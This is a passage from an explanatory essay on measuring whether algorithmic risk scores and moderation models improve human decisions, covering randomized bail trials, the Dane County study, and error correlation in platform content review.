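Randomization makes it possible to measure a change in accuracy without knowing what detained defendants would have done. Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 600 return to court and 100 don't. With the score, they release 720, of whom 625 return and 95 don't. A decision is correct if the judge releases someone who returns or detains someone who would not have returned. If F people in each arm would fail to return when released, the number of correct decisions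 is

released and returned + (F − released and failed to return).

That gives 500 + F correct decisions without the score and 530 + F with it. F is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both arms, so it cancels out. The score therefore added 30 correct decisions.

The method compares judges who have the score with judges who don't. It can only give a range for the algorithm alone, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained in both arms. In the table of 1,000 defendants, the algorithm alone could have made from 210 fewer to 90 more correct decisions than the judge.

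Imai and co-authors applied this approach to the Dane County trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The risk assessment did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the assessment. This differs from what Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found for most judges, but the two studies covered different courts and algorithms and measured accuracy differently. Whether judges add anything to a risk score evidently depends on the judge and the score.

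### Content review

Online platforms use models to find posts that may break their rules, and human reviewers check some of the results. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but not how often reviewers and the model make the same mistakes. A separate score for the model can't show whether a reviewer would correct its mistakes, so the reports have the same gap that Sangster and Manker found in the weather service's records.

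Selective labels can be a problem here too. If reviewers mostly see posts that the model has flagged, a platform can learn from their records how often they correct its false alarms, but very little about the harmful posts it missed. The platform would also need to send reviewers a random sample of unflagged posts.

The correct answer is also harder to establish than in forecasting, because it usually comes from another reviewer's reading of the rules. Suppose a model mislabels 100 posts, and an auditor who can see its labels accepts half of those mistakes. The audit will find only 50 of the model's errors. On the 50 posts where it misses the error, it will count reviewers who copied the model as correct and those who disagreed with it as wrong. To measure the error correlation properly, a platform would have to hide the model's labels from auditors. To measure how seeing the labels affects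 reviewers, it would also have to randomize which reviewers see them.
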